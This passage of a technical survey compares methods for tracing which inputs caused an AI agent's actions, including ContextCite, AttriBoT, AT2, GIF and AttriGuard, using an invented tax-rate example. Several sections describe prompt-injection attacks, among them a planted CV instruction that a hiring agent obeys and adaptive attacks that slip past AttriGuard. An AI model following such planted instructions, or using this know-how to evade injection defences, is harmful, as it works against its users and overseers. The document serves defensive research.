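Suppose that in the invented run the model writes 0.19 with probability 0.95 if rates.yaml or the test log is in the context, and with probability 0.05 if neither is. Leave-one-out removes one file at a time, and removing either one leaves the probability at 0.95, so each file scores ln 0.95 − ln 0.95 = 0. A reader would conclude from these scores that neither file mattered, although removing both would almost certainly have changed the number the model wrote.

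ContextCite avoids this result because it removes several sources at once, and both files are missing from about a quarter of its random samples. If we ignore the other 19 reads and fit the formula to the four possible cases, each file gets a weight of 2.94 and b is −1.47.

| Files in the context | True probability | True logit | Logit from the fitted formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | −2.94 | −1.47 |
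| rates.yaml only | 0.95 | 2.94 | 1.47 |
| Test log only | 0.95 | 2.94 | 1.47 |
| Both | 0.95 | 2.94 | 4.42 |

Adding rates.yaml raises the logit by 5.89 when the test log is missing and doesn't change it when the log is present. The weight of 2.94 is the average of the two effects. The LASSO penalty, at the strength Cohen-Wang and colleagues use, would lower the weight by only a few hundredths. Both files now show up as likely sources, an improvement on leave-one-out. But the formula is off by 1.47 in every row, and with both files present it predicts 4.42 where the true value is 2.94. It also predicts that removing rates.yaml would lower the logit from 4.42 to 1.47, when it would actually change nothing.

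The weights alone can't tell the owner of the billing program that either file was enough. Two files that each contributed separately could also have weights of 2.94. A formula with an extra term for the pair would fit all four rows exactly:

logit f(v) = −2.94 + 5.89 v_rates + 5.89 v_log − 5.89 v_rates v_log.

The negative term cancels the contribution of the second copy. But 21 sources form 210 pairs, and estimating the extra terms would take more ablations.

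Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect the linear formula to fail when many sources contain the same information. They suggest holding back a few ablations and checking the scores against them, for instance with LDS. The formula could easily pass that check here. It correctly ranks the case with neither file last, which gives an LDS of about 0.82 over the four cases in the table. Comparing the predicted logits with the true ones would show the error more clearly than comparing the rankings. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, object more generally that fitted surrogates have no guarantee of accuracy and can fail when pieces of context interact.

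More copies make this worse. If any one of k copies is enough, each gets a weight of 5.89 / 2^(k−1), which is 1.47 for three copies and 0.37 for five. A random ablation has a 1 in 32 chance of removing all five copies. In about 36% of runs with 32 ablations, none would remove all five, and ContextCite's results would not show that the number depended on the files.

Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, found the same splitting of scores among copies in real documents. They took facts from long reports and papers, gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, the text of six pages, and ran ContextCite with 128 ablations over blocks of text. When a fact appeared only once, its block had an average rank of 2.7. When the pages also contained a copy, the block the dataset lists as evidence fell to an average rank of 13.0 and received about a third of the score. All the copies together received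 about as much as a single block did when there was no copy. The rankings changed somewhat between 64 and 128 ablations, so Yuan and colleagues report only averages. A reviewer who opened the top five sources for each edit would often miss a source that belongs among them.

In the main sample, about a fifth of the questions had a copy of a needed fact outside the listed evidence, and for financial reports the share was about half. Code repositories probably contain such copies too, because a setting often reappears in tests, logs and documentation.

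If someone knows where the copies are, they can remove them together. Yuan and colleagues tried this on 25 questions that Qwen3-4B had answered correctly and whose evidence had a copy in the input. The model still answered 76% correctly after they masked the listed evidence, and 20% after they masked every copy. Removing one location shows whether the answer needs that location, and removing all of them shows whether it depends on the fact, but neither shows which copy the model read. For edit 7, removing both files would show that the number depended on them, but no pattern of removals would show whether the model read it from rates.yaml or the log.

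Copies are hard to find. Yuan and colleagues tried accepting every candidate page that contained the key number or phrase. They found 88% of the pages with copies this way, but only a quarter of the accepted pages had one, because the same number often appears with an unrelated meaning. In a repository, 0.19 could also be part of a version number.

The model's training can act as another copy of a value. If the tax rate were Germany's standard VAT rate of 19%, the model might write 0.19 with no file in view, and no ablation can remove that knowledge. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tests whether removal scores can distinguish between claims that a model took from retrieved passages and claims that it remembered. It uses AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. On Qwen2.5-7B, ContextCite with 64 ablations per claim scored 0.507, and leave-one-out scored 0.541 on the same claims.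 According to the paper, when evidence is redundant, the model can still produce the same value from other sources or from memory, so removing the source it used has little effect. This result covers only one model, but it's a reason not to treat a low score as proof that a file went unused.

### Applying ContextCite to an edit

An agent's edit is a tool request, so the text of that request can take the place of the response. For edit 7, the context C would be the results of the 21 reads. The query Q would be the developer's instructions, the tool descriptions and the user's request, which are never removed. The log already contains the exact text of the tool request, so the owner of the billing program could compute the scores weeks later. They would need a model that returns the probability of a text they supply. Anyone running an open-weight model can get this probability, but a hosted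 service may not provide it.

ContextCite can score any run of consecutive tokens, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues call a statement. If the statement is tokens i to j of the response, the function becomes

f(v) = p(rᵢ … rⱼ | ABLATE(C, v), Q, r₁ … rᵢ₋₁).

The statement could be the whole diff (the text that the edit adds and removes), but smaller pieces are more informative. If the statement is the path `billing.py`, AGENTS.md should score highly, because it contains the rule about where constants belong. If the statement is the number 0.19, rates.yaml and the test log should share the credit, and AGENTS.md should get almost none. Scoring the pieces separately would distinguish control influence over the location from content influence on the value. It also avoids a problem with the perplexity test of Siddiqui and colleagues, which averages one important digit with dozens of predictable tokens.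 The extra scores take almost no additional compute, because each pass through the model already gives the probability of every token in the request.

Each score is conditional on the response so far, the tokens r₁ to rᵢ₋₁, which ContextCite never removes. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." A context that contains the birth year should score highly for the first sentence but may score nothing for the second, because the model can work out the age from the first. The same problem would arise in edit 7 if the model wrote that the rate is 0.19 and then made the request in the same response. The number in the request would be nearly certain whichever files were missing, so both files would score close to zero. The owner would have to score the first place where the number appears, or the whole response.

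The same thing happens across calls. If the ablations leave the agent's own note of the tax rate in the context, rates.yaml gets no credit for an edit it may have caused through the note.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues estimate that scoring with 32 ablations takes about 32 times as much compute as generating the response, although the passes can run in parallel. With whole files as sources, leave-one-out needs fewer passes. Edit 7 would take 22 with leave-one-out and 32 with ContextCite. Each edit has its own context, so the ten edits in the invented run would take 175 passes with leave-one-out and 320 with ContextCite. In a run this short, the benefit of the extra passes is a better chance of detecting repeated information.

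Cohen-Wang and colleagues also had the model answer Hotpot QA questions again using only the short documents that contained the highest-scoring sentences. The answers improved slightly when they used the top two to eight sentences to choose the documents. An agent system could likewise regenerate an edit from its highest-scoring sources before applying it. As with the regenerated outputs of Siddiqui and colleagues, the new edit could depend only on the sources kept, at least within that call. But a system that kept only the top two sources for the number 0.19 would probably keep rates.yaml and the test log and drop AGENTS.md, so the constant might end up in a different file.

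### Agents, code and long runs

Cohen-Wang and colleagues did not test ContextCite on agents, code edits or long runs. In their datasets, a model receives one context and writes one answer, and no answer becomes part of a later context. They kept only examples that fit within Llama-3-8B's 8,192-token limit, with 512 tokens reserved for the response. The results of 21 reads could easily exceed that.

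Parts of a codebase depend on each other in ways that sentences in a news article usually don't, which could make a linear formula less accurate. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues used single words instead of sentences as sources, ContextCite still matched or beat the other methods, but its LDS was lower, and they suggest that stronger dependencies between words may be one reason. Removing text can also change the meaning of what remains. In their example, the context says that John lives in Boston, that Charlie lives in New York, and that "he" sometimes visits San Francisco. Without the sentence about Charlie, "he" refers to John. If an ablation removes the file that defines a function but leaves the files that call it, the agent has a different programming problem, and the probability of its edit may change for reasons unrelated to what it took from the missing file.

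Recent work on agents has mostly removed inputs in simpler ways. In *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) labeled the component that was the main cause of an action in more than 1,300 agent runs. They report reference results for leave-one-out and for a method that measures how much each successive component adds, but not for a fit to random ablations. Whether ContextCite's better handling of repeated information carries over to agents is therefore still untested on that benchmark.

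## AttriBoT, AT2, sketching and GIF: cheaper estimates of influence

The compute needed to attribute an agent's edits depends mostly on how finely the inputs are divided. With whole files as sources, the ten edits in the invented tax-rate run take 165 leave-one-out removals or 320 random ablations. If each read returned 200 sentences and each sentence were a source, leave-one-out would need 33,000 passes. ContextCite would still need only 320 if 32 ablations per edit were enough, but they might not be, because the number needed rises with the logarithm of the number of sources. If the same number of sentences mattered in both cases, edit 10, with 6,000 sentences in its context, would need about 1.7 times as many ablations as a typical 166-sentence article in ContextCite's tests.

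Doubling the number of sentences in the context doubles both the number of leave-one-out passes and the length of each, so the computation for one edit grows fourfold.

### How AttriBoT speeds up leave-one-out

AttriBoT starts by avoiding repeated work. A transformer, the type of neural network behind these models, computes intermediate results for each token that depend only on that token and the ones before it. Removing the 15th of 21 files doesn't change the results for the first 14, so the software can save and reuse them. Over all 21 removals for edit 7, it processes 210 file-lengths of text instead of 420. According to *AttriBoT*, this caching made leave-one-out about 1.6 times faster in practice, and the scores changed only through rounding.

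An agent's run can be analysed with even fewer passes if the context for each edit is an exact prefix of the context for the next. One pass gives the probability of every token in a text, so someone can remove rates.yaml from the record of the whole run, pass the rest through the model once, and read off the probabilities of all the later edits. The tax-rate run would then need 30 removals instead of 165, or 32 random ablations instead of 320. Leave-one-out on sentences would need 6,000 passes instead of 33,000. Agent systems that summarise or delete old material don't meet the prefix condition.

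AttriBoT also searches in stages. It first removes groups of sentences, such as paragraphs, one at a time and keeps the groups whose removal lowers the response's probability most. It then removes single sentences from a context that contains only those groups. For edit 7, this could mean removing each of the 21 files in turn, keeping the top three, and then removing each of their 600 sentences in turn. That takes 621 passes instead of 4,200, and most of them process a context one-seventh as long. The method relies on a group's score being close to the sum of its sentences' scores. In a test with Llama 3.1 70B on the question-answering dataset Hotpot QA, the two had a correlation of 0.97.

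That search fails at the first stage in the tax-rate example. Because rates.yaml and the test log contain the same number, each scores zero, like the 18 files that had no effect. The search would probably keep AGENTS.md, choose the other two files almost at random, and never examine the line with the wrong rate. Repetition within one file does less harm. If only one file gave the rate, but gave it twice, removing that file would show its importance, although each of the two sentences would score zero when the search tested them individually.

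The largest saving comes from using a smaller model. AttriBoT takes the response that the large model wrote and measures how much removing each source lowers the probability of that response in a small "proxy" model. On Hotpot QA, the sentence scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a correlation of 0.94 with those from the 70-billion-parameter model, and the scores from a 1-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.88. A more careful version uses the proxy only to discard unlikely sources, then rescores the rest with the large model. The 8B model's ten highest-scoring sentences included 85% of the sentences that stood out in the large model's scores, so rescoring only those ten would miss the other 15%.

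The experiments used three question-answering datasets, with contexts ranging from Wikipedia articles to whole research papers. For each question, a statistical test identified the sources with unusually high leave-one-out scores in the large model, and the researchers measured how near the top each faster method ranked them. The combined shortcuts ran more than 300 times faster than leave-one-out and still ranked those sources better than attention, gradients or similarity of meaning did. Attributing a response this way takes about a thirtieth of the time needed to generate it.

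This test measures agreement with leave-one-out, so a method could pass it perfectly and still give rates.yaml a score of zero. It also puts ContextCite at a disadvantage, because ContextCite is not designed to reproduce the effects of single removals. When several files in a repository contain the same setting, the faster method is more likely to miss the source.

### Attention as evidence

A transformer already computes attention weights, in many components called heads, each time it writes a token, so reading the weights takes almost no extra computation. Researchers have disputed for years whether these weights explain anything. In 2019, Jain and Wallace found that attention weights agreed poorly with other measures of importance and that changing them often had little effect on the output. The same year, Serrano and Smith found that the weights helped predict the effect of setting a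 weight to zero, but that gradients predicted it better. In ContextCite's tests, the average weight over all heads was accurate for one model and poor for another.

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, suggest that averaging is the problem, because heads do different jobs. In their example, a model answers a question about the distances of a kicker's field goals. One head attends to the three distances in the text, while two others attend to unrelated words. Their method, AT2, gives each head a coefficient that says how far to rely on it:

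score(s) = θ₁a₁(s) + θ₂a₂(s) + … + θ_H a_H(s),

where a_h(s) is the attention that head h pays to source s, summed over the source's tokens and averaged over the tokens of the response, and H is the number of heads in the whole model.

To choose the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 2,000 examples, removed a random half of the context 32 times for each, and found the coefficients whose scores best predicted the resulting changes in the response's probability. This takes about 64,000 passes, but only once per model. ContextCite would use as many passes on 2,000 edits, which is 200 runs the size of the invented example. Once the coefficients are chosen, scoring a new response takes less than half the time of a single pass, even if the software has to recompute the attention weights.

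Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on summarization and question answering with Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini. AT2 did about as well as fitting a separate formula to many ablations of each example, and better than gradients or average attention. It still did well on the Phi model, where average attention did badly. Coefficients learned from a general collection of instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself. This matters for agents because nobody has a large labelled set of agent edits to train on. But general instructions with a passage of text attached differ greatly from a long record of file contents and test logs, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues did not test AT2 on such a record.

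They did test a case that resembles the agent's note about the tax rate. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the researchers used AT2 to score the sentences of that reasoning, along with any supplied context, as sources of the final answer. The same approach could score the note as a source for edit 7, alongside rates.yaml and the test log. If the note got most of the score, the owner would still have to attribute the note to find the file it came from.

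Attention might also help where removal fails. If rates.yaml and the test log contain the same number, the heads that copy numbers might attend to one and ignore the other, which would suggest where the model read it. But Cohen-Wang and colleagues both train and grade AT2 on the effects of removal, and in this case those effects can't show whether AT2 picked the right file. Attention weights also point to positions, and by the model's later layers each position holds information from earlier text as well as its own. High attention to the number in the test log could partly reflect what the model had already taken from rates.yaml, if it read that file first.

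### Estimating every removal from derivatives

Liaw and colleagues study how many model calls it takes to estimate all the leave-one-out values within a given error. Their method assigns each source a variable w, which is 0 when the source is fully present and 1 when the model can't attend to it. The quantity of interest, such as the log-probability of the agent's edit, is a smooth function φ of these variables. Its derivatives at zero measure how it changes as attention to the sources is first reduced.

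One backward pass through the network gives the slope for every source. The slopes would be enough if φ were linear in each dial, but removing a file turns its dial all the way, and φ usually curves over that range, so the estimate also needs curvature and higher-order terms. Computing all of them is impractical because 6,000 sentences have about 18 million pairs, each with its own second-order term.

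The sketch avoids this with random numbers. It gives every source j a random number g_j, moves all the dials together in proportion to those numbers, and records how the slope for source i changes. That change combines the effects of all the sources, each multiplied by its own random number. Multiplying it by g_i and averaging over several random draws cancels the other sources' effects and leaves only the curvature for source i. (The random numbers are complex, so the multiplication uses the complex conjugate of g_i.) Each draw can be used for every source, and the same calculation gives the higher-order terms too. The algorithm then uses some ordinary calls on the sources whose estimates look least reliable.

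For an error of ε, the number of calls is proportional to √log(1/ε) / ε and doesn't depend on the number of sources. Liaw and colleagues prove that no method restricted to the same kind of call can do better by more than a constant factor. An earlier technique that they adapted for comparison needs a number of calls proportional to 1/ε², and somewhat more as the context grows.

All this depends on an assumption called stability. For every positive B and every order r, the combined size of the order-r terms must be at most α(B)/Bʳ, where α(B) doesn't grow with the length of the context. The proof uses B = 4 and bounds the error by ε × α(4), so a small ε doesn't guarantee a small error if α(4) is large.

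With the constants in the proof, the algorithm would save no computation on the tax-rate run. With ε = 1/16 and a 1% chance of failure, it would make about 19,500 calls. That is more than the 6,000 sentences before edit 10, so it would remove each sentence in turn instead. Constants in proofs are often far larger than necessary in practice, but each call here also takes more compute than an ordinary pass because it computes gradients and higher derivatives.

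Repeated information weakens the guarantee as well. The exact formula for the two files that contain 0.19, written with dials, is

logit = 2.94 − 5.89 × w_rates × w_log.

Both slopes are zero, and the whole effect comes from the interaction between the files. If the model followed this formula between the extremes, α(4) would be about 67, and ε = 1/16 would allow an error of 4.2, which is large compared with the 5.89 change in the logit from removing both files. Even a perfect estimate would be zero for each file, because the method estimates leave-one-out effects. The averaging cancels the interaction term that would reveal the pair.

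Liaw and colleagues call their small experiment a proof of concept. They gave Llama-3.2-1B twelve short paragraphs, one of which said that a ceramic coating turns blue when heated, and asked for the colour. In an ordinary call, they removed the paragraph with the answer. They then kept that paragraph in place and used eight random draws to estimate the effect of removing each of the others. The sizes of the derivative terms fell over the four orders measured, as stability requires, and the sketch varied less between trials than the earlier technique. They note that removing each paragraph may be faster than sketching when there are only twelve.

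### GIF: disturbing a source instead of removing it

*GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026), short for Geometric Information Flow, disturbs a span of the input slightly instead of removing it. It adds a little random noise to the embeddings of one span, such as the text of rates.yaml, and leaves the rest of the input unchanged. Embeddings are the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. GIF then measures the mutual information between the noise and the next output token, meaning the number of bits of information that observing one gives about the other. If the noise barely changes the output probabilities, the mutual information is close to zero.

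Computing that exactly would mean averaging the model's output over all possible noise. Štorek and colleagues instead use a simpler system, called a Gaussian channel, which multiplies the noise by a fixed matrix and adds some noise of its own. They choose the matrix so that, for small disturbances, this channel responds as strongly as the model does. It takes three things into account: how the span's embeddings affect the model's internal state, how that state affects the score of each possible next token, and how much a change in those scores changes the probabilities. The mutual information of the channel has an exact formula:

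GIF = ½ [log₂(1 + τλ₁) + log₂(1 + τλ₂) + …],

where τ is the variance of the noise and each λ measures how strongly the output responds to noise in one direction. If the output responds in only one direction, with τλ = 3, the score is ½ log₂ 4 = 1 bit.

In GIF's main example, a hiring agent must recommend only candidates with at least five years of professional experience in Python and machine learning. An applicant's CV lists two years of JavaScript and some Python, and also contains an instruction to recommend the applicant regardless, at a salary of $200,000. The agent follows this instruction, and GIF assigns 82 bits to it, 27 to the system prompt with the hiring criteria, and 16 to the rest of the context.

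These figures are useful for ranking the spans, but they aren't shares of the decision. They depend on τ, which the analyst chooses, and they don't add up to a total. They also aren't literal amounts of information in the output. A single token from a vocabulary of 150,000 can carry at most about 17 bits, but the Gaussian channel has no such limit. A span's score is never lower than the score of any part of it, so a long log would have an advantage over a short configuration file unless the analyst compared single tokens, as Štorek and colleagues do in their experiments.

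### What "locally sound" promises

The formal result is

I(U; Y) ≤ GIF + o(τ) as τ approaches 0,

where I(U; Y) is the true mutual information between the noise U and the next token Y, and o(τ) is an error that shrinks faster than τ. So for ever smaller noise, GIF doesn't understate how much a span's disturbance shows in the next token. Štorek and colleagues checked the proof in Lean. They assume that the model's internal state responds almost linearly to small enough changes in the span, and they point out that the proof does not verify any deployed model.

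This is much weaker than the soundness of the join rule in FIDES, which never omits an input that mattered. It sets no limit on the error at any particular noise level, and it doesn't cover large changes such as deleting a file or replacing 0.19 with 0.21. Removing a source can have a decisive effect even if disturbing it slightly has almost none. The bound also covers only one output token in one model call, so influence that reached edit 7 through the agent's note has to be handled separately.

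GIF gives lower influence scores when the model is confident, because it weights changes in a token's score by p(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives that token. The weight is 0.25 at p = 0.5, 0.0475 at 0.95 and 0.0001 at 0.9999. Two files that agree can make the model almost certain of a number, and then neither may score highly. Noise has one advantage over removal here, because it can push "0.19" towards a different number and make the two files conflict, which might change the output. Štorek and colleagues did not test repeated sources separately, so it's unclear which effect is stronger.

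In practice their system also gives up part of the guarantee. It estimates a simpler quantity, the sum of the λs, by sending random vectors forwards and backwards through the network. This sum is an upper bound on the score, up to a factor of τ/2. The estimate ranks tokens well: even with the setting that uses the least compute, its rank correlation with the exact values was 0.957 over 150 output tokens. But the system then keeps only the highest-ranked tokens or spans, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the discarded ones had no influence.

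### GIF on agent benchmarks

Štorek and colleagues ran six open-weight models, from Qwen 3 8B to GPT-OSS 120B, on three benchmarks. AgentDojo and MSB contain planted instructions, and AgentDAM tests whether a web-browsing agent leaks private information. For each tool call, they ranked the input tokens by influence and measured the share of the top k that were part of the planted or private text. They then tested whether this share separated runs where the agent broke the policy from runs where it didn't. The table gives the AUROC for the top 50 tokens, averaged over the six models.

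| Method | AgentDojo | MSB | AgentDAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIF | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Gradient of the written token's score | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Attention, as in the earlier defence RTBAS | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.57 |

GIF generally beat attention by a wide margin, but on AgentDojo with Gemma 4 31B, attention scored 0.94 and GIF 0.80. GIF was barely better than an ordinary gradient, with a lead of at most 0.03 when only the top five tokens were used. The theory may give people a better reason to trust gradient scores, but it changed the rankings little in these tests. The baselines didn't include AT2 or ablation, so the experiment can't show whether attention with fitted coefficients would have matched GIF.

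The benchmarks have no labels for which input caused which tool call, as Štorek and colleagues acknowledge. AUROC therefore measures whether influence from known bad text is higher in runs where the attack worked. For edit 7, the owner needs to know whether the edge from rates.yaml is right and the 18 edges from irrelevant reads are wrong, which AUROC doesn't measure.

One AgentDojo run shows why it matters which part of the output is scored. A planted message told the agent to send the body of someone's email to an attacker's address. The agent sent a message to that address but included calendar details instead. The benchmark recorded the attack as a failure because the contents were wrong, but GIF attributed 31% of the information in the recipient's address to the planted text. In the terms of the tax-rate example, the planted text had control influence over where the message went. Scoring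 only the body of the email could have missed that influence.

Influence alone doesn't show that an action was wrong, because agents are supposed to act on much of what they read. Štorek and colleagues therefore gave a language-model judge the user's task, the proposed action and the one to three most influential spans, and asked it to allow or deny the action. The judge scored 0.97 to 1.22 times as high as it did when it read the whole run. Showing it one span cut its token use by 63% to 73% on AgentDojo and MSB, and by 19% to 24% on AgentDAM, where the agent keeps little history to cut.

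### Small models as proxies for closed ones

AttriBoT, AT2, the sketch and GIF all need the model's probabilities for a supplied text, and the last three also need its internals. Many coding agents run on hosted models that provide neither. An alternative is to give the run's log to a small open model and measure which inputs influence that model when it predicts the hosted model's edit.

GIF provides the most encouraging evidence that a small model can replace the original when estimating influence. Štorek and colleagues took AgentDojo runs by Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 120B and computed influence with Qwen 3 0.6B, which is 200 times smaller than GPT-OSS 120B and from a different family. The same judge then decided whether to allow each action. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, changed by at most 0.7 percentage points.

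That result is about detecting attacks and doesn't show that the two models relied on the same inputs. The small model only had to point the judge to the planted instruction, which the judge could recognise as an attack by reading it. An instruction that appears once and orders an unrelated action would stand out to almost any model, so a proxy that misjudged most of the other inputs could pass the same test. AttriBoT compared the scores themselves, but only between models of the same family and on questions whose answers were in the text. Both papers used open-weight models as targets, so neither shows how well a proxy matches a closed model.

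If removing rates.yaml makes 0.19 much harder for a small proxy model to predict, then the file contains information that makes the edit more likely for at least one model. That is closer to corroborative attribution than to contributive attribution. Whether the closed model used the file depends on that model's knowledge and how its developer trained it. The large model might have learned the rate in training, while the small one needed the file. The proxy could also underestimate the influence of a file such as AGENTS.md. A closed model trained to follow project instructions might put the constant in billing.py because of that file, while the proxy gave the instruction little weight and could predict the path from the user's request.

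The log may also be incomplete. If the service hides the model's reasoning, the proxy has to attribute the edit without text that was in the closed model's context. For example, if the model compared rates.yaml with the test log in its hidden reasoning and chose one, the proxy would measure the files' influence on the number without the reasoning that led to that choice.

Using a proxy is easier to justify when it only shortens the list of sources, as in AttriBoT's more careful version. With a closed model, the owner could replace the rescoring by removing each remaining source in turn and asking the model for the edit again several times. For edit 7, ten samples without each of three sources, plus ten with nothing removed, would take 40 calls. The results would be evidence about the closed model itself, but they would not cover any source the proxy had wrongly discarded.

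## AttriGuard and NeuroTaint: asking whether a tool call would still be made

ContextCite and its faster relatives measure how likely a model is to write one exact text. Rerunning a closed model with one source removed instead tests whether the agent would still make the same call with the same arguments. This works on a hosted model that reveals no probabilities, and the comparison can ignore differences in wording that don't matter. But each rerun gives only a yes or a no. Suppose that in the invented tax-rate run, the model would put the constant in billing.py 95% of the time with AGENTS.md in its context and 60% of the time without it. The file clearly affects the choice, but a single rerun without it would miss that effect 60% of the time.

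*CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) intervenes only when an agent proposes a privileged call, meaning one with serious side effects such as sending a message or writing a file. A small proxy model then computes how much the call's log-probability drops when the user's request or each tool result is left out, and divides each drop by the number of tokens in the call. If a tool result supports the call more than the user's request does, the system cleans that result, blanks out the reasoning the agent wrote after reading it, and lets the agent choose again. For edit 7 this would take 23 passes: one with everything, one without the user's request and one without each of the 21 reads. Although a proposed action triggers the test, the test still scores an exact string, and dividing by the string's length dilutes the effect of a single digit.

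He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, start from a similar quantity. They define the control effect of the tool results on a call c as

CE(c) = ln p(c) − ln p₀(c),

where p is the probability that the agent makes the call given its real history, and p₀ is the probability given a history in which tool results supply facts but cannot steer the agent. Because hosted models don't reveal these probabilities, AttriGuard runs the model once more on an altered history and checks whether an equivalent call appears.

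### What AttriGuard changes

AttriGuard is a defence against planted instructions. It assumes that a tool result may legitimately supply a number or an address but shouldn't decide what the agent does, so it rewrites tool results instead of deleting them. An auxiliary model (GPT-4.1-mini in the main experiments) turns code-like structures such as JSON into ordinary sentences and commands into third-person descriptions. It can also remove claims that one action is required for another, but this is off by default.

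At each step, the agent proposes tool calls from its full history. AttriGuard rewrites the newest tool results and adds them to the rewritten results it saved from earlier steps. It then sends the same model the user's request, the agent's past actions word for word, and the rewritten results. The model proposes calls again, but AttriGuard doesn't execute them. If an original call passes a comparison with these new calls, AttriGuard executes it. If not, AttriGuard returns an empty result with a warning to continue with the user's task.

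He and colleagues use what they call teacher-forced replay, which keeps the past actions fixed. Otherwise a second run would drift, and after a few steps its calls would differ for reasons unrelated to the rewriting. But the agent's own note about the tax rate also stays in the altered history, so the test misses any influence the files had through the note.

### How it compares the calls

A call fails if the rerun never calls the same tool. It passes if the rerun calls that tool with the same arguments, ignoring differences such as the order of fields. If only the arguments differ, another model judges whether the original call is still consistent with the user's task, given the calls in the rerun.

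The judge's lenient instructions allow a call that resembles one from the rerun, and also one that is clearly a logical step towards the user's goal, even if the rerun took a different step. So a sensible call can pass even if the agent would not have made it otherwise. This matters a lot for coding agents, which use one editing tool for most of their writes. The tool name would nearly always match, but any small difference in the code would rule out an exact match, so the judge would decide.

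AttriGuard reduces chance variation by setting the model's temperature to 0, which makes it choose the likeliest token each time, and by fixing random seeds where possible. It also tells the agent to issue independent calls together, because a rerun might otherwise postpone a harmless call and make it seem to have disappeared. Some variation remained, which He and colleagues attribute mainly to hosted services sending requests to different machines. They repeated the main experiments five times, but each decision within a run rests on a single rerun. The judge allows differences that look harmless, but it doesn't measure how often the agent would act differently when rerun on an unchanged history.

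### Security, completed tasks and overhead

He and colleagues tested AttriGuard mainly on AgentDojo, with four models and four kinds of planted instruction. They left out 4 of 96 user tasks and 62 of 944 attack cases, in which the attack only changed the agent's text or the user had told the agent to obey an outside document. The table compares AttriGuard with an undefended agent and with CaMeL, the defence that writes its plan as program code. Completion is measured on tasks without attacks, attack success is averaged over the four kinds of planted instruction, and times come from runs with one of those kinds.

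| Model and defence | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded | Seconds per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, none | 57.6% | 16.9% | 11.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, CaMeL | 38.0% | 0% | 165.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, AttriGuard | 67.4% | 0% | 32.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, none | 59.8% | 15.5% | 14.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, CaMeL | 37.0% | 0% | 105.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, AttriGuard | 54.4% | 0% | 41.2 |

With Gemini, the agent finished nine more of 92 tasks under AttriGuard, though a step that only blocks calls shouldn't help it finish more. The instruction to issue calls together may have helped, or the gain may be due to chance. With Llama, completion in the travel setting fell by roughly 20%, because long sequences of calls gave the rerun more chances to differ. AttriGuard also about doubled the tokens Llama used, not counting those used by the auxiliary model.

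Tests of individual parts used GPT-4.1-mini. With only the first rewrite, 12.2% of attacks succeeded, and with the first two none did. Requiring arguments to match exactly, instead of using the judge, lowered task completion from 70.6% to 64.7%. All the completion rates in these tests are multiples of 1/34, which suggests that there were 34 tasks. In that case, using the judge would have added two completed tasks.

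In a harder test, an automated attacker that knew how AttriGuard worked had 200 attempts at each of 61 cases. It succeeded in 6.6% of cases with Gemini and 9.8% with Llama, compared with 25% to 82% against the competing defences. Every successful attack on AttriGuard got the agent to visit a particular website. The attacker only had to mention that more information was available there, without giving a command, so a rewrite that removes commands can't prevent this kind of influence.

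Other groups have since tested AttriGuard, most of them to promote rival defences. *SpanGuard* (2026) reports that 9.7% of adaptive attacks succeeded against AttriGuard with one search method and 19.4% with another. *Standing, Not Truth* (2026), which ran the released code, found a loss of 6.9% on benign cases and counted four model calls for each call AttriGuard checked.

Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Is Not Authority*, built 24 cases in which a user authorises an action but may leave out a detail. For example, a user asks the agent to pay Alice and either gives her account number or leaves the agent to look it up. The payment is identical either way. In all 24 cases, moving the detail into a tool result made the action look more like an attack, as measured by a reconstruction of CausalArmor's score. On average, this shifted the score further than changing the recipient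 to someone the user had not named. That is a serious fault in a security alarm, but the shift is correct for tracing, because the detail did come from the tool.

AttriGuard did poorly on these cases too. It blocked 47.1% of the authorised actions and 36.3% of the matching unauthorised ones, a difference that could be chance. More than half of the unauthorised actions passed automatically without reaching the later review, which was stricter with those that reached it. In a separate test on 14 complete tasks with conflicting outside text, the unauthorised outcome fell from 24.3% of runs to 2.9%, so the defence still worked against some attacks. Neither result justifies taking "survived" to mean that the tool results did not influence the call.

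### What AttriGuard would report for edit 7

If AttriGuard checked edit 7, the rerun would still contain the tax rate, because the rewriting preserves facts. The model would read in plain sentences that the rate is 0.19 and would probably write the same number. AttriGuard would then let the edit through and report that the user's request supports it. That is the right answer for a defence, but it doesn't help the owner of the billing program find the edits that took their value from rates.yaml.

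AGENTS.md is more likely to cause a difference. The rewriting instructions tell the auxiliary model to delete anything presented as an instruction to the AI assistant, and most of an AGENTS.md file consists of such instructions. Without the rule about constants, the rerun might put the tax rate elsewhere, and the judge would then have to decide whether billing.py was a reasonable choice. AttriGuard might block a correct edit unless its operator exempted the project's own instruction files. If it did, the owner would learn that something in the tool results had steered the agent, but not which file. *ActGuard* (2026) describes a competing defence that looks for the external evidence that led to a particular action, and contrasts this with AttriGuard's weakening of all observations at once.

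He and colleagues also expect problems when tool results consist entirely of code, because the facts and the cues that steer the agent then have the same formal structure, as when a configuration key is both a value and an instruction.

Getting derivation edges from this design would require neutralising one file at a time and rerunning the model after each. That takes 21 reruns for edit 7 and 165 for the whole run, not counting repeats to average out random variation. Each rerun would also generate a new call, whereas leave-one-out scoring only computes the probability of the original one.

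### NeuroTaint's graph

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, a system that does try to name the source. It analyzes the log of an agent's run afterward, including the agent's written reasoning. A policy file lists which tools count as sources, such as a web search, and which count as sinks, such as sending an email or writing a report. For each call to a sink, NeuroTaint looks for earlier source results that reached it.

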